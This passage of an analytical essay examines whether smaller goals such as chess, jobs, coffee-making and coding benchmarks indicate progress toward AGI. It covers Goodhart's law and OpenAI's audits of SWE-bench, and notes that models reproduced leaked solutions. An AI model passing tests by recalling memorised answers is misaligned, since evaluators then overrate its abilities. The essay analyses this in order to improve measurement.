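4. The attempt shows which obstacle is real.
5. It helps society prepare for effects that don't depend on AGI.

The net value of a project can be written as

V = U + pS − C.

A project is worth doing if U + pS is greater than C, where U is what the project is worth even if AGI never arrives, S is the extra value if it contributes to AGI, and p is the chance that it does. C is the cost, including whatever the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere. If U is 12 and C is 10, the project is worth doing even if p is zero. If U is only 6, its supporters have to believe that pS is greater than 4, so they are relying on AGI even if they don't mention it. The claim that any route to AGI would need the project's result adds only to pS, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks AGI is impossible.

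### Turing's child machine

Turing ended his 1950 paper with a practical proposal for building a machine that could do well in his imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. He estimated that sixty people might write the program in fifty years if they never had to discard any work, and he thought a faster method was desirable.

Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make it fairly easy to program. Experimenters would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He had taught a machine a few things himself, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a real success. He didn't know whether to begin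 with chess or English, and recommended trying both.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average judge at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes of questions, but his case for the child machine doesn't depend on that date. On almost any definition, an AGI would have to learn new things, so learning is a good candidate for an ability that every route to AGI needs. Yet Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that nobody in AI was trying to build a machine that started with a baby's reflexes and learned the rest.

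Turing may have been right that AGI needs learning, but his guess about how that learning would work was less well supported. Language models do begin with very little built-in knowledge, but they need far more text than any child hears or reads.

### What Lighthill would pay for

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for money for AI. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, the mathematician who warned of an explosion of possibilities, to survey the field as an outsider. After two months of reading and discussion, Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the research by its purpose:

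- **Category A, advanced automation.** Machines replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading printed characters, translating or proving theorems.
- **Category C, computer models of the central nervous system.** Scientists can compare these models with data from neurobiology and psychology.
- **Category B, the "bridge" between them, which also stood for "building robots".** A robot in this sense imitates some human abilities, such as coordinating eye and hand, without doing a useful job. It usually works in a tiny world, such as a table with coloured blocks on it.

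Lighthill accepted the aims of categories A and C, although he found progress in both disappointing. He wanted to judge advanced automation by the same standards as earlier automation. He saw no good reason for category B, the bridge, except its contribution to the other two, and he doubted that this was enough. He also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, but he called this idea highly uncertain. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected researchers to abandon category B within 25 years.

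Lighthill's standard is a strict version of the argument from usefulness, because U has to exceed C without any help from AGI. A machine that reads printed characters meets it easily. The standard works less well when nobody can tell in advance what will be useful. For example, the convolutional networks that learned to classify photographs in 2012 owed part of their design to studies of the visual cortex in cats. Lighthill thought automation and the study of the nervous system were distinct enough to have separate funding and departments, but a funder who kept them apart might have made that borrowing less likely.

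A useful result can also leave the hardest problems untouched. Lighthill gave automatic aircraft landing as a case where conventional engineering had done better than AI. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, agreed that nobody should use AI there, since radio signals tell the system exactly where the plane is and the runway is straight and clear. He wrote that AI would be necessary for landing on a dirt strip that the system had to find by sight and that might have cows on it.

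### Chess as a fruit fly

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a 1974 reply to Lighthill, McCarthy complained that Lighthill's three categories left out what AI researchers should mainly be doing. He thought they should study how problem-solving works, regardless of its applications or whether a brain or a machine does it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors."

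Chess also provided his best example of what a small goal can teach. The first people to write chess programs assumed that the rule for scoring positions was the crucial part. Experiments showed that the procedure for choosing which moves to examine mattered even more. When a program made a mistake, it had usually not looked at the right line of play at all. Learning where the difficulty lay would have been worthwhile even if AGI were impossible.

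McCarthy quoted a Soviet computer scientist who called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Geneticists chose the fly because it breeds quickly and is easy to keep, not because they wanted to improve fruit flies.

This reason for a smaller goal works only if researchers find out why a program succeeds or fails. McCarthy thought many didn't bother. He said much of AI had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper announcing it, often without a coherent account of how the program works. One newsletter printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as if nobody could examine how the programs chose their moves.

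Engineers may also reach a goal without solving the problem it was supposed to reveal. McCarthy expected that to play master-level chess, programs would need not only better search but also the ability to recognise the patterns that strong players call chess ideas. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov largely by searching on a huge scale. McCarthy complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

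MIRI gives a similar example. An AI scientist of the 1960s might well have thought that a car as capable as Google's driverless car meant AGI had arrived, because driving seems to require so much independent judgement. But Google's engineers made the problem easier by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand. A success is therefore evidence mostly about the obstacles to the method that succeeded.

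### A test made of jobs

By the 1990s much of the field had settled for specialised goals. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson described a shift from programs meant to solve problems in general to "performance programs", each competent in one limited area. He expected a swing back towards general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools, as people do. A language model that writes a proof and sends it to a proof-checking program fits that description fairly well.

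In 2005 Nilsson proposed the employment test, which the Foresight Institute, a technology research organisation, quotes at length. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. His sample of 22 jobs included dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and his answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

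Nilsson measured progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably:

progress = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ,

where N is the number of jobs on the list, and Jᵢ is 1 if a machine can do job i and 0 if it can't.

Whether a machine can do a job acceptably is much easier to check than whether it is intelligent, because employers already make that judgement about people every day. Nilsson's test also gives credit for partial success. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, thought that a good test should help researchers make progress, and a common complaint about the imitation game is that it offers no series of smaller challenges. Nilsson later asked only that machines be able to automate the jobs, because some jobs would disappear, as making buggy whips had. MIRI suggests setting a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence.

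The fraction can mislead, though. A machine that could do only 90 percent of the work in each of the 22 jobs would score zero, while one machine that could only wash dishes and another that could only proofread would together score 9 percent.

The score is also 50 percent whether one system does eleven of the jobs or eleven separate machines do one each. This is awkward for Nilsson, who opposed building a separate machine for each job. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him as rejecting "special-purpose systems" in favour of "educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs. In effect he was reviving Turing's child machine. To measure progress towards it, he would have needed to add a rule that a single system must learn every job on the list.

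A tool that helps a nurse do better work but can't replace the nurse also scores zero on the employment test. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to this general way of measuring AI. They argue that the field's dominant vision rewards copying people when it should reward helping them create and cooperate. Their objection is good if the aim is usefulness, but weaker if the aim is to find out how close machines are to human abilities, which was Nilsson's question.

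Goals that are easy to check may also be unrepresentative of other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If researchers choose goals because they are easy to check, their successes will make AI look more capable at other tasks than it is.

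### Coffee on the way to AGI

Adams and colleagues based their paper on a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where they tried to draw a roadmap to AGI. They had neither a clear starting point nor an agreed destination, so they first drew a landscape of human development from birth to adulthood, with the theories of the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky as its two axes. They placed seven scenarios on it as milestones, which different groups could reach by different routes. The scenarios included learning to play a variety of video games and Wozniak's challenge of making coffee in an unfamiliar house.

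The Foresight Institute treats the coffee test as a small part of the employment test, since a housekeeper's job includes it. The test is demanding because the house is unfamiliar. Adams and colleagues wanted tests in open surroundings, where a machine couldn't rely on a fixed library of objects, and they required that nobody reprogram the machine for each new task. Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, didn't meet the second condition, because using its technology in a call centre would have taken significant reprogramming.

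MIRI judged the coffee test to be probably easier than earning a university degree. That ranking looks doubtful now that language models prove research theorems while robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens.

If AGI includes physical skills, then by definition an AGI must be able to pass the coffee test, which requires making coffee in an unfamiliar house. Any route to AGI would therefore need this result, but it doesn't follow that researchers should work on coffee first, or that a method that works for coffee will help with the rest of AGI. Adams and colleagues quote a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray, whose list of requirements they had adapted, that a system that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the others without losing the ones it already meets.

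The order of the milestones is also open to question. Children learn to grasp objects years before they can reason about hypothetical cases, but language models learned to do such reasoning without learning to grasp objects. Human development is one route to general intelligence, and researchers can't assume that machines must go through the same stages.

A recent and more minor example comes from Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published book that calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature. Kriuk describes the argument as "not anti-AGI; it is anti-shortcut." The book lists seven problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve, such as learning from little data and learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Kriuk thinks most of them come down to adaptivity, the ability of a system to adjust itself without human help, and proposes to measure it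 by

α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ.

Here h is the number of settings a person has to choose for a new task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. A system that needs 5 settings instead of 50 and performs 95 percent as well as the specialist scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

This is a definite target, but it may not measure what Kriuk wants. A huge fixed model that needed no settings and matched every specialist would get a perfect score of 1. Such a model isn't adaptive by Kriuk's own definition, because it doesn't reconfigure itself for each task. Even if every AGI needs adaptivity, a high score on this index would not guarantee that a system is adaptive.

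### Effects that arrive without AGI

Kapoor and colleagues give a reason for studying smaller goals that doesn't require any view about AGI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think how fast society is transformed will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on the speed of technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, although both transformed society.

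Medicine is one of their examples. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. In a hypothetical case where discovery takes four years and trials take eight, using AI to cut discovery to one year would reduce the total from twelve years to nine. Even instant discovery would leave eight years of trials. Anyone who wants new treatments much sooner therefore has to ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers. That question matters whether AI reaches human level or stops well short of it.

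This is a strong reason to measure what AI can do and plan for it, but a weaker reason to build anything, because a company that automates an occupation causes the disruption that others have to prepare for. Evaluation comes closest to linking preparation with building. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation, STABL, that will repeatedly test whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" can serve as a similar warning, although the company also wants to use the intern.

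People who expect superintelligence soon think it would remove obstacles such as slow institutions, so preparations for gradual change would be inadequate. Kapoor and colleagues reply that proponents of this view often ignore the obstacles instead of explaining how AI would remove them. They haven't proved the view wrong, but better drug trials would be useful in most of the futures that either side expects, unless superintelligence arrives before anyone can carry out the reforms.

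### Should the field drop AGI as its goal?

Some critics want researchers to give up AGI as the field's goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that focusing on AGI leads people to choose goals badly. The shared term hides differences in what people want, and the goal's vagueness makes claims of progress hard to refute. Calling a system general also lets researchers put off deciding what it is for. The paper calls this "generality debt" because somebody will have to do the postponed work.

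They also think that money and luck often determine which goals people adopt, and they give the economic definition in OpenAI's charter as an example. They object that many communities have no real say in the goals of AI research, and that talk of AGI makes this worse. On this point they cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public charter contains no such condition. They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals, divide computing power more evenly among different approaches, and include more kinds of people in choosing the goals, such as experts from other disciplines and people the technology will affect.

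The case for specific goals is strong, and the quarrel over GPT-6 Astra illustrates what happens without them. But a specific goal can still be a bad one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise researchers for chasing top benchmark scores, which are among the most specific goals there are. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what counts as a benefit at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that there are established ways to test whether a technology meets people's needs, which is true of a hospital's scheduling software but less obviously true of a proof in number theory. They also accept that they can't rule out a better account of AGI that would avoid the problems they describe.

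Hanna and Bender (2025) are harsher in *The Myth of AGI*, describing AGI as a vague promise that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has said that people shouldn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also say that such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

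Their complaint could be justified even if AGI is possible, because it is about how people use the promise. But dropping the term "AGI" alone wouldn't solve the problem. Another of their examples is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who suggested that AI could solve the state's problems with traffic and homelessness. Promises like that can distract people from other remedies just as well, even without the term. A smaller goal should therefore face the same suspicion if nobody has said how or when to judge the result.

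Van Rooij has called the pursuit of AGI a waste of humanity's resources. This would follow if p were practically zero and the work had little other value, but her argument for a negligible p relies on a theorem that uses no facts about human behaviour. Her case would be more convincing if it left p open and focused on C. Money and computing power spent on ever larger models cannot be used for other methods or for problems outside AI. This is a good argument against a project whose only real attraction is AGI, but a weaker one against a project that also produces working software or new mathematics, because those results may repay the cost.

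Other researchers have the opposite worry, that smaller goals will distract the field from AGI. In his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson listed the tools that AI had produced and the fields that used them, from genomics to aeronautics, then observed that little work was being done towards human-level AI. Adams and colleagues thought that research groups needed a common goal to compare and combine their results. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, credited narrow AI's success to its lower ambitions, but denied that incremental work could "erode the mountain of AGI" without a conceptual leap first. If they are right, researchers could reach every sensible small goal they set and be no nearer to AGI. That would matter a great deal to people who want AGI, but it is no objection to pursuing smaller goals, such as translation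 or the analysis of medical scans, for their own sake.

The history of language models gives each side some support. In 2017 researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind most of today's models, and tested it mainly on translation, using standard scores that anyone could compare. It proved useful for far more than translation, which Alpcan and colleagues' argument gave little reason to expect. But much of the money for making such networks enormous, and finding out how far the method would go, came through companies like OpenAI, which had declared AGI to be its aim.

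## Does reaching a smaller goal show that AGI is closer?

Companies and journalists often describe an AI success as a first step towards something larger. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3, which one writer called a "step toward general intelligence." Critics say such descriptions commit the first-step fallacy, which is treating an early success as evidence that the final goal lies on the same path.

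### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Hubert Dreyfus credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen the mistake in machine translation. After solving many problems in their first year, many researchers felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel wrote that the solved problems were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", and that the few left over were very hard. Asia Times (2020) quotes his 1960 complaint that this illusion also led researchers and their sponsors to hold out for fully automatic translation instead of settling for partly automated systems, which they already knew how to build.

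Bar-Hillel made the same mistake himself. In 1959 he repeated an estimate that a reliable machine for reading print was five years away. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that nobody had built one, although the project to fly to the moon, which had been science fiction in 1959, was well under way.

The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal." Dreyfus replied with his best-known image, saying that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. In his brother Stuart's version, the climber is a monkey. The climber does get a few metres closer to the moon, but can climb no higher than the top of the tree.

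A program called STUDENT shows how this can happen in AI. Daniel Bobrow of MIT wrote it in the 1960s to solve algebra problems stated in English. It split sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and turned the pieces into equations, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies." Bobrow called the program a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language. Dreyfus objected in 1972 that it worked only because the pieces of an algebra problem must form solvable equations. Ordinary conversation has no such constraint, and five years after Bobrow's claim nobody had extended the method to conversation.

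In his last paper on the subject, *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) replaces the tree with a hill and says that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. He adds that there is "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI", or even that AI is possible. He is right that a limited success guarantees nothing, but it can still be a reason to think AGI is more likely.

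### First steps that did lead to the moon

A partial success can use a method that would also reach the final goal, but the progress made so far is a poor guide to whether it does. In March 1926 the American engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, less than many people had climbed in trees. Getting better at climbing trees would never have taken anyone to the moon, but the rocket that took astronauts there in 1969 also burned liquid fuel.

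In Goddard's case there was a better guide. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published an equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁).

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass before the burn, and m₁ is its mass afterwards. The equation shows that a rocket doesn't need air or ground to push against, so rockets also work in space. It also lets engineers calculate how much fuel a journey needs. AI has no equivalent equation. Scaling laws predict how much better a language model will get at predicting text as the model and its training data grow, but they don't predict which other abilities will come with that improvement, or whether those abilities will ever amount to AGI.

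Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked in 2020 whether language research was climbing the right hill, the question that van Rooij and colleagues quote. They had doubts because they believed a system can't learn what language means from its form alone. To illustrate this, they imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. The octopus might pass for one of them in small talk, but if the other person asked how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it would have nothing useful to offer.

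*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) answers the question about the hill with a "resounding yes." It argues that learning from patterns of word use has proved by far the most accessible approach, compared with formal logic or hand-built stores of knowledge. That is a good reason to pursue the approach, but it doesn't show that the approach leads to AGI, because the more accessible of two methods can still fall short of the goal. The paper also predicts that future systems will combine techniques from several approaches.

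Without a theory like Tsiolkovsky's, the best clues come from how a method succeeds. If its success depends on something the final goal lacks, as STUDENT's depended on algebra, the method probably won't go much further. It is a better sign when a method spreads to tasks nobody designed it for, as the transformer spread from translation to almost everything language models do.

It is also a good sign when a method overcomes an obstacle that its critics named in advance. Language models now give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, which Bender and Koller said their octopus could not do. They could reply that sensible words don't prove understanding, and that many of today's models learn from pictures and human feedback as well as text. But the octopus's useless answer was the testable part of their argument.

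Reaching a smaller goal can also bring AGI closer when AGI requires a different method. For example, a program that writes good software might help researchers find that method, even if the program itself could never become an AGI.

### How much a success should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more exact. Let M be the claim that present methods lead to AGI, and let T mean that a machine reaches some target. Then

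P(M | T) = P(M) × P(T | M) / [P(M) × P(T | M) + P(not M) × P(T | not M)].

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives M a probability of 20 percent. The target has a 90 percent chance of success if present methods lead to AGI, and a 60 percent chance if they don't. If a machine reaches the target, the probability of M becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

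Now suppose that the target had only a 10 percent chance if present methods don't lead to AGI. Success then raises the probability of M to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The two cases have the same starting probability and the same result, and differ only in how likely success was if present methods are a dead end. A success is therefore strong evidence only if people who doubt those methods had good reason to expect failure. The monkey's climb is no evidence at all, because its chance of climbing the tree is the same whether or not trees lead to the moon.

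A failure can be more informative than a success. In the first case, missing the target would have lowered the probability of M from 20 percent to about 6 percent, while hitting it raised the probability only to 27 percent.

The figures of 60 and 10 percent are judgements, and people are tempted to adjust them once they know the result. An enthusiast may say that no doubter thought the success possible, and a doubter may claim to have expected it all along. Doubters' earlier written predictions are therefore valuable, and they differ. John Lucas thought machines would outdo people at almost everything, so a machine proving a famous theorem is hardly any reason to abandon his doubts. Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on material absent from their training, so a model winning the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 counts more against their view.

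Several successes can add up to stronger evidence, but only if each tests something new. In the first case, success multiplies the odds on M by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten such successes, if independent, would turn odds of 1 to 4 into about 14 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. But if the ten targets were programming tests that all required the same skill, a machine that passed one would probably pass the rest, whether or not its methods led to AGI. The last nine successes would then add little evidence. For the same reason, a long list of benchmark records can be weaker evidence than it looks.

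### When a score stops measuring the ability

These calculations assume that the machine reached the target because it has the ability being tested. If there is a 50 percent chance that the test's answers leaked into the training data, and any model would pass after such a leak, the result is weaker evidence. In the second illustration, the chance of a pass becomes 95 percent if present methods lead to AGI and 55 percent if they don't. A pass then raises the probability of M from 20 percent to only about 30 percent, instead of 69 percent.

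Leaks are hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option. That is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. They also cite a review of 55 studies, which found no consistently reliable method of detecting leaks.

A score can mislead even without a leak if people try hard enough to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

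Landgrebe and Smith apply the law to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically shifts each rating by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

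The name of a test can add to the confusion. Mitchell borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND." He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Similarly, after models beat people on benchmarks with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset," one headline was that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of that skill, and models could often answer correctly using statistical shortcuts.

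Goodhart's law matters most when there is an easier way to raise the score than acquiring the ability. Teams built cars specifically to win DARPA's desert race, but a car could finish only by driving the course. Programming tests are easier to game because a model can pass by reproducing someone else's solution from memory.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the programming test whose results OpenAI no longer reports, contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after three experts reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

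By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the test was to blame. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The 59.4 percent with serious flaws break down as follows:

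- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't require. One test needed a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

These 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the 500. If those were impossible to solve from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that.

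OpenAI also found that some problems had leaked to the models. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

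Tests that reject correct answers make a model look less able than it is, while leaks make it look more able. These errors may not cancel out, and they can combine, because a test with a hidden requirement favours a model that has already seen the solution. Landgrebe and Smith use the audit to argue that high scores on the benchmark don't show general ability. The leaks support their argument, but the faulty tests mean that some models could solve more problems than their scores suggested.

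OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but later found serious faults in that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. The best score had nevertheless risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so models must have passed some of the broken problems. Some had lax tests that accepted incomplete solutions. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the problems, and judged about another 25 percent to be broken in other ways. A model that failed all of that 25 percent could score only about 75 percent, so models must have passed some of those too, perhaps by guessing a hidden requirement or by having seen the solution.

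OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The test's faults were there from the start, so they can't by themselves explain a gain of 57 points. OpenAI found far fewer leaks than in the older test, so much of the gain probably reflects better programming. The gain is therefore decent evidence that models got better at programming, but much weaker evidence that they got closer to AGI.

### Why no single ladder leads to AGI

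Even an accurate score measures only some abilities, and a machine can excel at one task yet fail at another that people find much easier. Mitchell quotes Marvin Minsky's summary that "easy things are hard." The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He thought a billion years of evolution had made people so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how complicated these abilities are.

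This pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, is not a fixed law. In 2021 Mitchell still counted conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines. Language models have since become good at it.

Human exams are a poor test of machines because machines' abilities are uneven. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also follow a simple conversation and notice when a client is upset. Examiners don't need to check for these skills because human abilities tend to come together. A machine's abilities may come in any order and combination, so a machine that passes the exam may still lack these skills.

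A scale of AGI levels can hide this unevenness. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AI performance: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. An expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a virtuoso the 99th. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses three levels: embryonic, superhuman and ultimate AGI.

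Suppose one system performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks and at the 10th percentile on four others, while a second system performs at the 55th percentile on all ten. The first system is a virtuoso if a level requires success on most tasks, but it falls below competent if a level requires success on every task. The second is competent under either rule. We can't tell from either ranking which system is closer to AGI unless people agree on how much the four weak tasks matter.

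DeepMind's scheme explicitly allows a system to be much better at some tasks than at others. This is realistic, but it means the first system could have gone from competent to virtuoso without improving at any of its four weak tasks. If AGI requires those tasks, the main obstacles to it would remain.

A list of separate abilities is less tidy than a sequence of steps, but it shows which successes would be most informative. If AGI includes physical skills, a robot that reliably made coffee in strangers' kitchens would be better evidence of progress towards it than another record on a programming test, because doubters still have good reason to expect failure at household work.

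## What does a well-stated smaller goal look like in practice?

OpenAI has set two dated goals short of AGI, and the deadline for one of them has passed. In a livestream on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki announced plans for AI "research interns" by September 2026 and "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Later a viewer asked when AGI would happen. Sam Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded." He thought it "much more useful" to aim for the automated researcher and "define what that means" than to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

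Altman admitted that the dates might be wrong and said OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before." A complete target also needs a task, a threshold, conditions and a judge. Pachocki described the interns as "quite capable" and said they would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers by using a lot of computing power. Neither he nor Altman named a test, a pass rate or a judge when they announced the goals.

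### The intern arrives

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had its research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction," including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is clearer than the October 2025 wording, but it sets a different standard. A system can carry out such tasks without speeding anyone up, for example if checking its work takes a researcher as long as doing the task would.

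The word "can" also doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. A system that finished one three-day task in twenty could do such tasks in one sense, but it would be too unreliable to do an intern's job. OpenAI wrote the definition, collected the data and decided that it had passed, "according to our measurements."

The most quoted of those measurements was that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. As Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure means that for each eight-hour human day, OpenAI counted 24.8 hours of agent running time, added up across all the agents working at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread it as meaning that agents produced more than three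 days of research output for each human day.

If a researcher runs three agents for a workday and all three fail, the figure still rises by three agent-workdays. A slow agent also adds more to it than a fast one that does the same job. The figure is good evidence that researchers use agents heavily, and they probably wouldn't if the agents were useless, but it doesn't show whether the intern passed.

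Success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI program to sort its researchers' requests by how long a person would have needed and to judge whether the agents succeeded, leaving out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't disqualify the intern. But tasks that take a few days are several times longer, and OpenAI's written account includes no success rate for them.

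### Better numbers in November

OpenAI published more useful figures on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

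OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do. This could matter a great deal. Suppose agents always succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If 26 percent of the tasks are easy, the overall rate is

0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 10 = 23 percent.

If researchers learn what agents are good at, and 72 percent of the tasks they hand over are easy, it becomes

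0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 10 = 46 percent.

The rate has doubled although the agents are no better. The 46 percent figure could instead understate the improvement if the October tasks were harder, since OpenAI had found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work over time.

Keeping the task the same rules this out, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours of working time to speed up a script that trains a model, and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task and compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than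 without it. But a similar test that included a group without AI would have suited Pachocki's original promise that the interns would accelerate researchers.

OpenAI's staff were enthusiastic about the agents but also criticized them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would, hypothetically, have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop." They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

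### How long a task can a machine finish?

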